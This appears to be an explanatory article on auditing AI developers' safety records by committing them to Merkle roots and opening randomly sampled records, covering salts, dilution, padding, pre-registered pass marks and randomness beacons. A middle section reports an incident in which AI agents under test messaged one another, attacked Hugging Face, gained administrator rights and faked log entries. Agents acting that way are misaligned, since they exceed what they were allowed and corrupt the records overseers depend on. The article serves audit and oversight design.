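# Random Sampling Audits of Cryptographically Committed AI Safety Records

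## What a sampling audit of committed safety records is

A sampling audit of committed safety records lets an outsider check an AI developer's internal safety files. The developer first publishes a short cryptographic value that fixes the contents of every record it holds for some period. An auditor later picks records at random, and the developer must produce exactly those records in a form the auditor can check against the published value. Financial auditors have long used sampling, and cryptographic methods for fixing data without revealing it are decades old, but combining them to audit evaluation results and release approvals at AI companies is still a proposal.

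A record is one entry in the developer's safety files, such as the result of an evaluation or a signed approval to release a model. Large developers produce thousands of records and have good reasons to keep most of them confidential. For example, a report on whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous information. But confidentiality leaves the developer in control of the evidence about its own conduct. It can show an auditor only the favorable records, rewrite an unfavorable one before the audit, or deny that a record exists. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a similar problem with private AI benchmarks, whose maintainers cannot publish the test questions without risking that they end up in training data. The usual remedy is to disclose a random sample, but this fails when the data holder draws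 the sample, because the holder has an incentive to cherry-pick and no outsider observes the draw.

A hypothetical developer commits 12,000 records in one quarter: 60 release and safeguard approvals, 540 dangerous-capability evaluation reports and 11,400 routine evaluation runs. These records are the population. The auditor opens 300 of them, or 2.5 percent.

### Commit, challenge, open

To commit to a record, the developer combines it with a salt, which is a secret random number, and runs the result through a hash function, a public calculation that turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that share a hash. The salt makes it infeasible to guess a short or predictable record and confirm the guess from its hash. Without the salt,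 someone who suspected that a release form contained the word "approved" and one of five managers' names could hash every combination and look for a match.

Publishing 12,000 separate hashes would do the job, but a Merkle tree reduces them to one. The developer combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until a single value remains at the top, the root. With four records, and H standing for the hash function, the whole tree is:

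```
h1 = H(salt 1, record 1)      h2 = H(salt 2, record 2)
h3 = H(salt 3, record 3)      h4 = H(salt 4, record 4)

h12 = H(h1, h2)               h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)
```

The developer publishes only the root. If the auditor asks for record 3, the developer opens it by handing over the record and its salt, along with two neighboring hashes, h4 and h12. The auditor computes h3 from the record and salt, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. The two neighboring hashes are the inclusion proof. They let the auditor confirm that record 3 belongs under the root without learning anything about the contents of the other three records. If the developer had softened a sentence in record 3 after publishing the root, h3 and h34 would be different, and the computed root would not match the published one.

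Inclusion proofs stay short as the tree grows, because doubling the number of records adds only one hash, so a record among 12,000 needs at most 14 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), which applies logs built on such trees to the actions of AI agents, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites, already uses the same structure. *MemMark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for the long-term memory of AI agents, stores an inclusion path with every entry, so an auditor can check one surviving entry against the root without reconstructing the rest of the log. This matters for safety files because the auditor will never see most of them.

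Once a developer has committed to its records, it can no longer rewrite them, but it could still open only its 300 most presentable ones, each with a valid proof. The challenge prevents this by using a seed, a random value that the developer could not know when it published the root of its Merkle tree, to determine which records it must open. The seed has to come after the commitment, because a developer that knew the list earlier could prepare 300 good records and neglect the other 11,700. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a provider trained a model honestly, explicitly assumes that random selection happens after the provider has finished training and posted its commitments, so the provider cannot predict which parts of the work will be checked.

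Committing a record does not make it true. If an employee writes down a false result and the developer commits it the same evening, the record will still match its commitment when the developer opens it a year later.

### The closest worked-out design

The closest thing to a full design of this kind in AI concerns computing hardware. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with catastrophic AI risk. It starts from an arms-control-style agreement between rival states and works out how one side could check what the other's data centers had been running.

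Simple devices called network taps sit on the cables of the monitored servers and hash the traffic that crosses them. The hashes go to the verifier, while the traffic stays in the building. The operator stores the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, along with a manifest of what each stretch of hashes corresponds to. The verifier can challenge a random subset at any later time. The operator then feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers on site, where machines trusted by each side check it against the hashes, rerun the AI computation and screen it for forbidden uses. If the machines agree, a short verdict leaves the building, which may contain only the list of challenged hashes when nothing is wrong.

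Several of the draft's rules would carry over to safety files. An operator fails a challenge if it cannot produce the data behind the challenged hash, even if it has lost the file, or if the data it produces does not match the hash. Challenges can also target old commitments, so a cheater could be caught by screening software that did not exist when it committed the data. Similarly, a developer that commits its records in 2026 would have to consider what an examiner might recognize in 2028.

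Cankaya also gives an economic reason why samples can suffice, borrowed from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A party that wants to avoid discovery will not cheat if the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The sample then needs to catch only one instance of cheating. The argument weakens if the cheater can pass off each anomaly as a malfunction. Either a hardware fault or deception can cause a hash mismatch, so the draft calls for an agreed procedure of escalating disclosure to tell them apart, but it does not specify what an investigation would involve.

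Evaluation reports and approvals differ from network traffic in ways that mostly make the auditor's job harder. A tap automatically hashes everything that crosses the cable, but an employee has to write a safety record and the developer has to include it in the commitment, so omission is a much larger worry. The verifier's machines can rerun a computation and compare the output. An auditor can sometimes rerun an evaluation, but a human examiner has to read the minutes of the meeting to assess the managers' judgment that a safeguard was good enough. The audit is easier in other respects, because it needs no taps, guarded enclosures or mutual inspection of optical parts, and 12,000 documents a quarter is far fewer than the millions of workloads a day that Cankaya expects to screen.

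### Commitments that developers already publish

No frontier developer appears to have published cryptographic commitments to its evaluation or approval records. The closest existing practice covers software vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that an Anthropic model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so the researchers could not responsibly describe them. Instead, they published hashes of several findings and promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

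Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 hashes on November 2, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Each is the hash of a structured document that records details such as the project, the flaw's location, its severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that once the disclosure window closes, anyone can download the document, hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, even for a finding it withdraws.

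The ledger shows that a leading developer can routinely run a commitment scheme over thousands of confidential items. It lacks the random challenge of a sampling audit, because Anthropic opens findings on its own schedule and no outsider can pick a sealed entry and demand to see it. If the company withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger shows only its hash and commitment date from then on. A random challenge would be most useful for these entries. Another limitation is that the commitment dates come from the company's own records, and Anthropic notes that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash.

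*Safety cases we can check together*, a forum proposal, would extend the idea to safety testing. It calls for a published identity hash for each deployed version of a model, and for unalterable records of the test runs behind its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The proposal notes that frontier models currently have no such hash, so users cannot confirm that the model they are using is the one the developer tested.

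### How outsiders check developers at present

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed scheme so far for what such audits should involve. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Duration | How the auditor treats records | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
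|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Reads limited documents about one system; relies heavily on the company's statements | Achievable now |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Reproduces a sample of internal evaluations; reviews release checklists, escalation logs and decision records | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Reviews major decisions as they happen; receives detailed logs with cryptographic provenance | Possibly early 2027, given heavy investment |
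| AAL-4 | Continuous | Works from tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Possibly late 2027, given heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for leading companies. They acknowledge that audits at these two levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. They introduce sampling at AAL-2 but tamper-evident logging only at AAL-4. That delay is understandable for a developer's whole infrastructure, but it seems unnecessary for a file of evaluation reports and approvals, since hashing 12,000 documents and publishing one root requires no new technology. Sampling from committed records would give an AAL-2 audit some protection against deception.

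METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside check carried out at an AI company. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to message one another and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. The parties agreed on seven questions, including one added at OpenAI's request, and ruled out others, including how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The investigators could request data but could not pull it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

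The team began with about 285 transcripts of agent runs that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to roughly 1,300. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had. To test completeness, the team drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant board activity. This was a good small sampling audit, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

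OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. By then, according to the company, agents had gained administrator rights on a system that ran the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out. Hashes published as the messages arrived would have shown whether any were changed afterward. But a commitment would not have exposed the entries that agents faked during the run, which appeared in about 7 percent of the transcripts, because those entries were already false when they would have been hashed.

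OpenAI invited those investigators in voluntarily, but Illinois has now made outside audits compulsory for some developers. The audit requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 computing operations. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, these companies must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's safety-framework provisions, including the framework that each must write and follow. The auditor is entitled to unredacted access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer may require review on its premises and restrict note taking, copying and the removal of materials.

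The earlier California and New York laws, which supplied the template for Illinois's, require developers to assess their risks, publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report incidents (Cooley, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no counterpart to Illinois's audit duty in either state. In Illinois, the developer sends the authorities a redacted copy of the audit report, and DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for the audit duty, so any deterrent effect would have to come largely from publicity.

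### Why sample if the law already grants access?

Hashes and random draws are useful even to an auditor with a legal right to everything necessary, because the auditor won't have time to read it all. At an assumed 20 minutes each, the invented developer's 12,000 records for the quarter would take 4,000 hours, about two years of one person's work, while 300 records would take 100 hours. The auditor will therefore sample, and the developer may influence which records are chosen. An auditor who works on the developer's premises and relies on its staff to navigate an unfamiliar filing system can end up with a selection that suits the developer, even if no one lies.

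AI has weakened the argument for sampling on the grounds that there are too many records to read. The investigators at OpenAI used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have AI agents read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. Agents could screen all 12,000 records in a similar way. But METR found the agents' judgment unreliable, caught some of their errors only after a while, and still had to defer to them on much of the material. An auditor could estimate how much the agents had missed by having people closely read a random sample.

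Even an auditor who read every page would learn only what the files contain on the day of the visit. Under an annual audit, a record may be a year old before an outsider sees it, and the audit section of the Illinois act does not require developers to commit to its contents in the meantime. Publishing a root each quarter would commit them to those contents. It would also make the copying restrictions less limiting. An auditor who may not take documents away could still keep the root and the numbers of the opened records, which disclose nothing confidential. A later auditor could then demand the same records and confirm that the developer had shown both auditors the same text.

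Random selection is a poor way to follow a lead, however. Tens of thousands of agents took part in OpenAI's tests, but only about 1,200 used the message board, so a random sample of transcripts would have been mostly irrelevant. A keyword search found the right ones. Similarly, an auditor who hears that a March release was rushed should read the March approvals and interview the people who signed them. Random sampling should complement this targeted work by checking records that nobody had a reason to suspect. The Illinois act allows both approaches. It requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and describe their methods in the report, but it doesn't prescribe how to choose which records to read.

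## Preparing and committing the records

An auditor can draw a fair sample of 300 records from 12,000 only if both sides already agree on which records make up the 12,000. Otherwise, the developer could later decide that a bad evaluation run was a debugging session, or that a release decision made in a chat thread never produced a record, and the root would cover only what the developer chose to file. Preparation therefore starts with written rules about what to record, before anyone computes a hash. The invented developer's rules sort the quarter's records into three classes.

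| Class | Records | What one record covers | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and safeguard approvals | 60 | One decision to release a model version or change a safeguard | Who decided and when, the model version, the reports the decision relied on, any conditions |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation reports | 540 | One report on one model version in one risk area | Pass criteria, test set, settings, results, authors |
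| Routine evaluation runs | 11,400 | One run of an automated test suite, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped | Settings, scores, start and end times, reason for any early stop |

### What goes into a record, and when

The auditor draws whole records, so their size affects what a sample can find. If the developer bundled a week's routine runs into one record, an examiner would face nearly 900 runs and would probably skim them. If the developer split each evaluation report into single pages, an examiner might open the page with the reassuring conclusion and never see the results that contradict it. A record should be the smallest item that someone can judge on its own. An approval should include the hashes of the reports it was based on, so the examiner can ask for exactly the versions the managers had.

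Existing logging systems for AI agents offer some models for the fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes each agent action in eight fields, from the action the model proposed to its effects. The human approval field holds the approver's identity, the request they saw and the time. The paper recommends adding a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that specific action, which would suit a release approval equally well. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) logs each decision of an automated policy filter with a hash of the exact policy text that produced it. A release approval could likewise carry a hash of the safety framework in force that day, so that nobody could defend a March decision by citing a framework that the company loosened in May.

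If the developer publishes a root only once a quarter, it has up to three months to rewrite a record before the text is fixed. Agent logs have the same gap between published roots, and Bindschaedler and colleagues narrow it by publishing more often. The invented developer computes a salted hash of each record on the day it is completed, and every evening it publishes a small root over that day's hashes, about 133 on average. At the end of the quarter, it gathers the same hashes into one large tree, whose root defines the population. When it opens a record, it supplies an inclusion proof for each root, so the auditor can confirm that the record belongs to the population and that its text has not changed since the evening of the day it was completed.

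A published root shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not when it was written. If a model is released on the morning of March 4 and that evening's root covers an approval dated March 3, someone could have written the approval after the release. Approvals therefore need an earlier deadline than other records. The developer should publish a root that covers the approval before the release takes effect. With daily roots, this would delay a launch by a day at most.

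Evaluation reports go through drafts, and the developer should commit the version that managers saw when they decided, not one that staff polished later. Corrections can go into a new record that contains the old record's hash, so that an examiner who opens one can ask for the other.

The developer must keep both the contents and the salts for as long as anyone may demand an opening. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that if the contents are lost, the commitment still proves that a log existed, but nobody can recover what was in it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not preserve about 10 percent of its agents' activity logs from that incident.

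*Right to History* points out that the EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months. That would be too short for safety files that are audited annually. A period of several years, announced with the commitment, would cover annual audits and also let a later auditor reopen a record. A record that the developer cannot open within that period should count as a failed opening, as lost network traffic does in Cankaya's hardware design.

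*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* specifies 32-byte salts, so 12,000 of them take up only 384 kilobytes. The paper's software derives all the salts for one commitment from a single secret, so the developer has only one value to back up. But a developer that lost the secret and had no copies of the salts could not open any of its records, and a thief who obtained the secret could test guesses against every public hash.

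### Building the tree

The developer has to fix the format of a record down to the byte before hashing it. If one program writes a score as 0.5 and another writes it as 0.50, the hashes differ even though the score is the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format with a prescribed order of fields and a single way to write each number. They avoided JSON, a common text format, because its rules leave such details open.

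Getting a format right is harder than it sounds. *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, an article by the developer of a small evaluation tool called PRML, describes writing the first version in Python in a weekend. Rewriting it in JavaScript, Go and Rust then exposed a different bug in the specification itself each time.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it lets one hash stand for two records. If a format runs the fields together, a report with 1 critical finding and 23 minor ones produces the string 123, and so does a report with 12 critical findings and 3 minor ones. The developer could commit one and open the other. Beshane avoids this by writing the length of each field in front of it and keeping the fields in a fixed order. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) formally requires any two different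 events to differ in at least one encoded field, because the proof that a piece of evidence fits only one event would fail otherwise.

Long reports and their attachments can stay in their original files. The record then contains a hash of each file, which fixes the file's contents as firmly as including them in the record would.

With H again standing for the hash function, the developer computes three kinds of value:

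```
salted hash = H(salt, record)
leaf        = H(00, position, salted hash)
inner node  = H(01, left hash, right hash)
```

The prefixes 00 and 01 distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Without them, someone might pass off an inner node as a leaf, and one root could represent two different lists of records. *Right to History* uses the same prefixes, which come from Certificate Transparency. The position number ties each leaf to one place in the list. It follows a definition in *PrivaDE* (2025), a scheme for assessing data before a sale.

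Fixed positions also let the auditor check how the developer classified its records. The hypothetical developer puts its approvals at positions 1 to 60, dangerous-capability reports at 61 to 600, and routine runs at 601 to 12,000. If the auditor draws position 45 and finds a routine run, the developer has misfiled it or inflated the number of approvals.

Pairing 12,000 leaves gives 6,000 nodes, and repeated pairing gives 3,000, 1,500, 750 and then 375. Because 375 is odd, the last node has no partner, and a common solution is to pair it with a copy of itself. A list that ends with a duplicated entry can then have the same root as a shorter list without the duplicate, so Beshane checks every proof against a signed count of the leaves.

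An inclusion proof contains 14 neighboring hashes, one for each round of pairing, and at 32 bytes each they take up 448 bytes. Tests in *Right to History* also produced 448-byte proofs for a log of 10,000 entries, because any log with 8,193 to 16,384 leaves needs 14 rounds. The proofs for all 300 opened records would take up about 134 kilobytes.

Finally, the developer signs a short statement containing the root, the count for each class, the dates covered, a hash of the recording rules and a hash of the previous quarter's statement. The last hash chains the statements together, so nobody can remove or replace an old one without breaking the link from the next. The auditor needs to get the key for checking the signature from an independent source, because a forger could sign a false statement and attach a matching key.

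A signature does not stop whoever holds the signing key from signing two conflicting histories and showing them to different people, a limit Beshane acknowledges for the same kind of chain. To rule this out, the developer has to publish each statement in a place it cannot later edit.

### Dilution with harmless records

A developer could follow all of these steps and still weaken the audit by committing too many records. Suppose the hypothetical developer ran a trivial automated test every eleven minutes throughout the quarter and filed each run as a record. That would add about 12,000 harmless records and double the population. The chance that a sample of 300 includes one particular failing record would fall from 2.5 percent (300/12,000) to 1.25 percent (300/24,000). All the added records would be accurate, and every inclusion proof would be valid.

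Class counts make this kind of dilution visible. The number of routine runs would jump from 11,400 to 23,400 while approvals stayed at 60, and the auditor could ask why. But the auditor has grounds to object only if the rules already define which tests produce a record. The developer should change those rules only between quarters, and the hash in the signed statement shows which version applied.

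A company might also double its record count innocently, for example by having AI agents start running evaluations overnight. Fixing the sampling rate instead of the sample size works whether or not the growth is meant to hide something. In *Verifiable Random Sampling*, the data holder signs the rate as part of its commitment, so the sample grows with the population. If the count doubled to 24,000, a 2.5 percent rate would require the auditor to open 600 records instead of 300. That would double the auditor's reading time, and under a law like Illinois's the developer would presumably pay for the extra hours.

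### Hiding how many records there are

Competitors could use the same counts to estimate how much work the developer does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote a forum post about hashing the logs of AI agents. One commenter feared that published hashes would reveal information that companies would prefer to keep private. Another could think of only the number of agent runs that would leak, and suggested that a company could obscure it by also publishing hashes of random strings.

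Another suggestion was to publish a commitment to the hidden state of the whole log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. If an incident later required disclosure, the company could reveal one entry along with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The proof would show that the entry belonged to the log and that the company had never edited or deleted any entries.

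The worried participant conceded that something like this could probably obscure the signal, but said that raw totals over time might reveal how much AI labor a company uses. A dip when employees were offline might also suggest how closely people had to supervise the agents. The participant added that there could be leaks nobody had anticipated, and that the hashes would become a valuable target if someone ever broke the hash function.

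That last danger seems less serious for confidentiality than for the audit. A 32-byte hash is too short to contain a forty-page report, so even a broken hash function would not reveal the text. But it might let the developer find a second text that matches an old hash, and the commitment would then no longer bind the developer to the original.

A Merkle tree already does much to hide the number of records, because its root is 32 bytes long whether it covers 50 records or 50,000. If the hypothetical developer publishes its daily root on schedule, even on days with no records, outsiders learn nothing about its workload from the roots. They can still learn it from the published counts, which the auditor needs to guard against dilution.

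Each dummy used to hide those counts must be provably empty. The developer can make one by hashing a salt together with a fixed word such as "empty". The dummy looks like any other leaf until the auditor draws it, when the developer reveals the salt and the auditor recomputes the hash. The developer cannot pass off a real record as empty, because that would require two different inputs with the same hash. Hashes of random strings would be a bad choice for dummies, because the developer would have to tell the auditor that there was nothing to open, and it could say the same about a failing record.

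The invented developer could add 4,384 such leaves to its 12,000 records to fill a tree of 16,384, and publish only the larger total. The auditor would then need about 410 draws (300 × 16,384 / 12,000) to reach 300 real records. The 110 or so empty leaves drawn would add almost no work, because they contain nothing to read.

Even with padding, the auditor could estimate the total number of records from the share of empty leaves, to within about 700 either way. Padding also conflicts with publishing exact class counts, so the developer would have to pad each class separately, put only a salted hash of the true counts in the signed statement, and reveal the counts and salt only to the auditor.

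A padded tree has a further advantage if its size stays the same every quarter and the auditor always draws 410 leaves. Each leaf then has a 2.5 percent chance of selection, no matter how many of the others hold real records. Adding harmless records to dilute the sample would only fill empty leaves, and would not lower any other record's chance of selection until the tree was full.

### Committing the pass mark before the test

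Committing an evaluation report on the same day can still be too late, because staff could see a score of 83 percent and then write that the pass mark was 80 before hashing the report. The Pre-Registered ML Manifest (PRML), a small open format, addresses this. Before a test, the user writes nine fields into a text file, including the metric, the threshold, a hash of the test data and the random seed. A command-line tool called falsify puts the file into a standard form and hashes it. The user can also get a timestamp from an independent service and add an entry to a public log. A sealed mode publishes only the hash and the timestamps.

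After the test, the tool compares the result with the threshold and checks that the file still matches its hash. In the project's example, a score of 0.934 passes a threshold of 0.85. If someone lowers the threshold to 0.80 after locking the file, the tool reports tampering, even though the score passes both thresholds. An adapter connects PRML to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework. The sample command in falsify-inspect's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* locks a requirement that a model refuse at least 95 percent of harmful requests in a set of 500.

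There is some evidence that evaluators need such a tool. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government program, asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. PRML's author read all 29 case studies the program published and reports, in a funding request on the charitable funding site Manifund, that a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three.

PRML covers much less than a sampling audit needs. According to the documentation for falsify, a timestamped file does not show that the test ran afterward, that the reported score is true or that the threshold was sensible. There is also no standard way yet to link the file to evidence from the run. The format does not require a developer to disclose every file it locks, so a developer could lock ten files with ten thresholds and later show only the one whose threshold the model met. An auditor could look for locked files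 that no report cites if the invented developer had to list every locked file among its committed records and include the hash of the applicable file in each of its 540 reports.

The tool is also young and little used. One person wrote all four versions of the software, and in Manifund's *Independent cryptographic review of PRML* the author asks for money to have an outsider try to break it. The author will put the project into maintenance mode if, by February 1, 2027, nobody requires PRML for accepting an evaluation, no paying customer has signed up, and no evaluation framework has built it in.

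### What the logging costs

Preparing and committing the records takes negligible computing time at this scale. Beshane measured a prototype on an Apple M4 Pro computer. Logging and signing one decision took a median of 0.14 milliseconds when the program did not wait for the disk, and 16 milliseconds when it waited until the disk confirmed the write. Waiting matters because otherwise a crash can erase a record that the system has just reported as filed. At 16 milliseconds each, the invented developer's 12,000 records for the quarter would take a little over three minutes. Building and signing a tree over 100,000 records took about a tenth of a second.

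Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event on simulated agent workloads. At that size, the quarter's records would take up about 6 megabytes. Software can fill in the 11,400 routine records, but people have to write the 600 approvals and reports. If the required fields and signatures added ten minutes to each, they would take staff 100 hours a quarter, the same amount of time the auditor would need to read the sample.

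## Drawing the sample so that neither side can steer it

After the hypothetical developer publishes the root over its 12,000 records, it must open a sample of 300. A short program can select all 300 from one random value, called the seed. For the sample to be fair, the developer must commit to its records before the seed exists, and the seed must be one that neither the developer nor the auditor can predict or choose.

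A developer could exploit early knowledge of the list, but auditors can have motives to cheat too. An auditor hired by the developer, as the Illinois act requires, may want to spare its client, while a hostile auditor with a source inside the company could steer the sample toward records it already knows are bad. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) describes the same two abuses in product inspections. Public randomness also protects an honest auditor from being accused of either.

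The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has to get this order right every year. It randomly picks ten volunteers for the committee that nominates its leaders, using public lottery results as the seed. In *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025), the committee's chair, Benno Overeinder, moved all the lottery draws to after July 7, the deadline for contesting the list of volunteers, in response to feedback about the schedule.

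### Why the developer's own root makes a weak seed

If the root itself is the seed, the developer can work out the sample before it publishes the root, and rebuild the tree if it dislikes the result. The root is otherwise the most convenient seed, because it looks random, everyone can see it, and nobody has to wait for it.

Suppose 120 of the hypothetical developer's 12,000 records are failing records, meaning that each would show a breach if someone opened and properly examined it. The chance that 300 random openings miss all of them is

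```
(11,880 / 12,000) × (11,879 / 11,999) × … × (11,581 / 11,701) ≈ 0.047
```

or about 4.7 percent. Each new root gives the developer a new sample, so it would need about 21 tries on average (1/0.047) to find one that misses every failing record. Changing a single salt is enough to get a new root, and a laptop could run through 21 of them in well under a second. With 600 failing records, an honest draw would miss them all only about once in 6 million times. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second would still find such a root in about three minutes.

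Daily roots make this harder, because they fix the salts of records from earlier days. But the developer could swap two routine runs in the quarterly list, which also changes the root. Even if the rules prescribed the order of the list, the developer could still vary the salts of the last day's records. In some zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographers safely derive challenges from the prover's own commitment, but there the chance of a challenge that favors a cheating prover is so small that no computer could find one.

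The remedy is to mix the root with a random value generated after the root is public. *OVIG* computes its audit seed this way, hashing the provider's committed roots with a later value from a blockchain or public randomness service. The hypothetical developer would then get one try, with a 4.7 percent chance of success.

The developer could sign 21 different statements and, once the random value is out, present whichever one gives the most convenient sample. The audit rules therefore need to name one place and one deadline for publishing the statement, and treat a second signed statement for the same quarter as a breach.

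### Where the random value can come from

Dice are the easiest source of randomness to understand. Pennsylvania election officials start their audits by rolling 20 ten-sided dice in public (Route Fifty, *Pennsylvania's election audit starts with a roll of the dice*, 2023). Observers have to trust the dice and the people rolling them. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten warn in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* (2008) that a dishonest official could swap in crooked dice or make one side sticky, and that nobody could prove afterward that the dice had been fair. If someone refuses to roll, a substitute can take over, because refusing reveals nothing about the result. But anyone with the power to declare a roll invalid afterward could reject a result they dislike.

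The seed must also come from enough dice. With only three ten-sided dice, there would be 1,000 possible samples. The developer could compute all of them in advance and put its 120 failing records in the positions drawn least often, raising its chance of escaping detection from 4.7 percent to roughly 20 percent. Rescorla (2009), in *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, simulated a similar attack on auditors who read from a random starting place in a published table of 200,000 random numbers. To catch tampering in 10 of 1,000 precincts with 99 percent probability, the auditors would have needed to check 368 precincts with a truly random sample, but they needed 540 against an attacker who knew the table. Twenty dice give 10^20 possible seeds, far too many to exploit in this way.

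A randomness beacon publishes fresh random values on a schedule. The one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) posts 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST signs and time-stamps each value, called a pulse, and includes the hash of the previous one, so not even NIST could change an old pulse unnoticed. Anyone can look up the pulse for a given minute years later. But users have to trust NIST not to calculate pulses early and leak them, because outsiders cannot fully check how it generates them. The beacon can also miss a pulse. If the audit's rules then allow a different one, a beacon operator who disliked a sample could suppress the pulse to get another draw.

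The drand network spreads this trust over many organizations. According to Cloudflare's *League of Entropy*, its members include Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the Ethereum Foundation. Each member's computer holds a share of a secret key, and more than half of the computers must cooperate to produce each value. drand's *Security Model* explains that an attacker who controlled enough of them could calculate every future value but not change any. For a sampling audit, that would be almost as bad as letting the developer choose the seed, because a developer who knew next month's value could try different roots against it.

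If too many drand computers go offline, the network stops producing values. An attacker who holds the last missing share can also delay a value and see it before everyone else. The audit rules should therefore name a numbered round and require the audit to wait for its value, however late it comes. Since the attacker cannot change the value, delaying it helps the attacker only if the rules allow a switch to another source.

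The developer and the auditor can also make a seed themselves, using a procedure called commit-then-reveal. Each picks a long random number and publishes a salted hash of it. Once both hashes and the root of the records are public, both sides reveal their numbers, and anyone can hash the two numbers together with the root to get the seed. Neither side can adapt its number to the other's, so one honest participant is enough to make the seed random. Calandrino and colleagues designed a paper version for elections, open to officials, candidates and concerned citizens. Each participant privately rolls five dice ten times and seals the 50 digits in an envelope, which officials later open in public.

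The draw is vulnerable because whichever side reveals second can calculate the seed before revealing its number and, if the sample looks bad, claim to have lost the number. If that led to a new draw, the invented developer's chance of a sample with no failing records would rise from 4.7 to 9.2 percent. The developer should therefore have to reveal first, and a refusal to reveal should count as a failed audit. The auditor could leave a sealed copy of its own number with a regulator, who would open it if the auditor did not reveal. These rules don't prevent collusion, since the two sides could agree on both numbers before the developer builds the tree. When the developer pays the auditor, the public has good reason to want a number from a third party.

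Using two beacons in sequence avoids most of these problems. Suppose the invented developer publishes its signed statement one evening. The rules could take the NIST pulse from noon the next day and the drand round due ten minutes later, and hash both with the statement. A dishonest operator at NIST would have to choose a pulse before the drand value existed, and attackers who controlled drand would not know the NIST pulse in advance. To steer the sample, the developer would need help from both. If the NIST pulse had not appeared by the time of the drand round, the rules would leave it out. The NIST operator would gain nothing by suppressing it, because they would have to decide before knowing what sample would result.

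Kelsey and colleagues give a method for combining beacons that publish at the same moment. Each pulse commits to a value that the next pulse reveals. The method is secure if one of two beacons is honest, but it aborts if either fails to reveal its value, so a dishonest beacon operator could still block an unfavorable draw.

### From the seed to record numbers

Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, sets out the IETF's method for turning a seed into a list. The method hashes the seed with a counter to get a series of large numbers, divides each by the number of people still in the pool, and uses the remainder to pick one. For the invented developer, with H again standing for the hash function, the calculation would be:

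```
seed     = H(signed statement, NIST pulse, drand value)
number i = H(seed, i)                          for i = 1, 2, …, 300
pick i   = remainder of number i / (12,001 − i), plus 1
```

Each pick is a position in the list of remaining records. If the first remainder is 44, the developer must open record 45, which is then removed from the list so that it can't be drawn again. If the second remainder is also 44, the developer must open record 46, which is now 45th in the list. By the last draw, 11,701 records remain.

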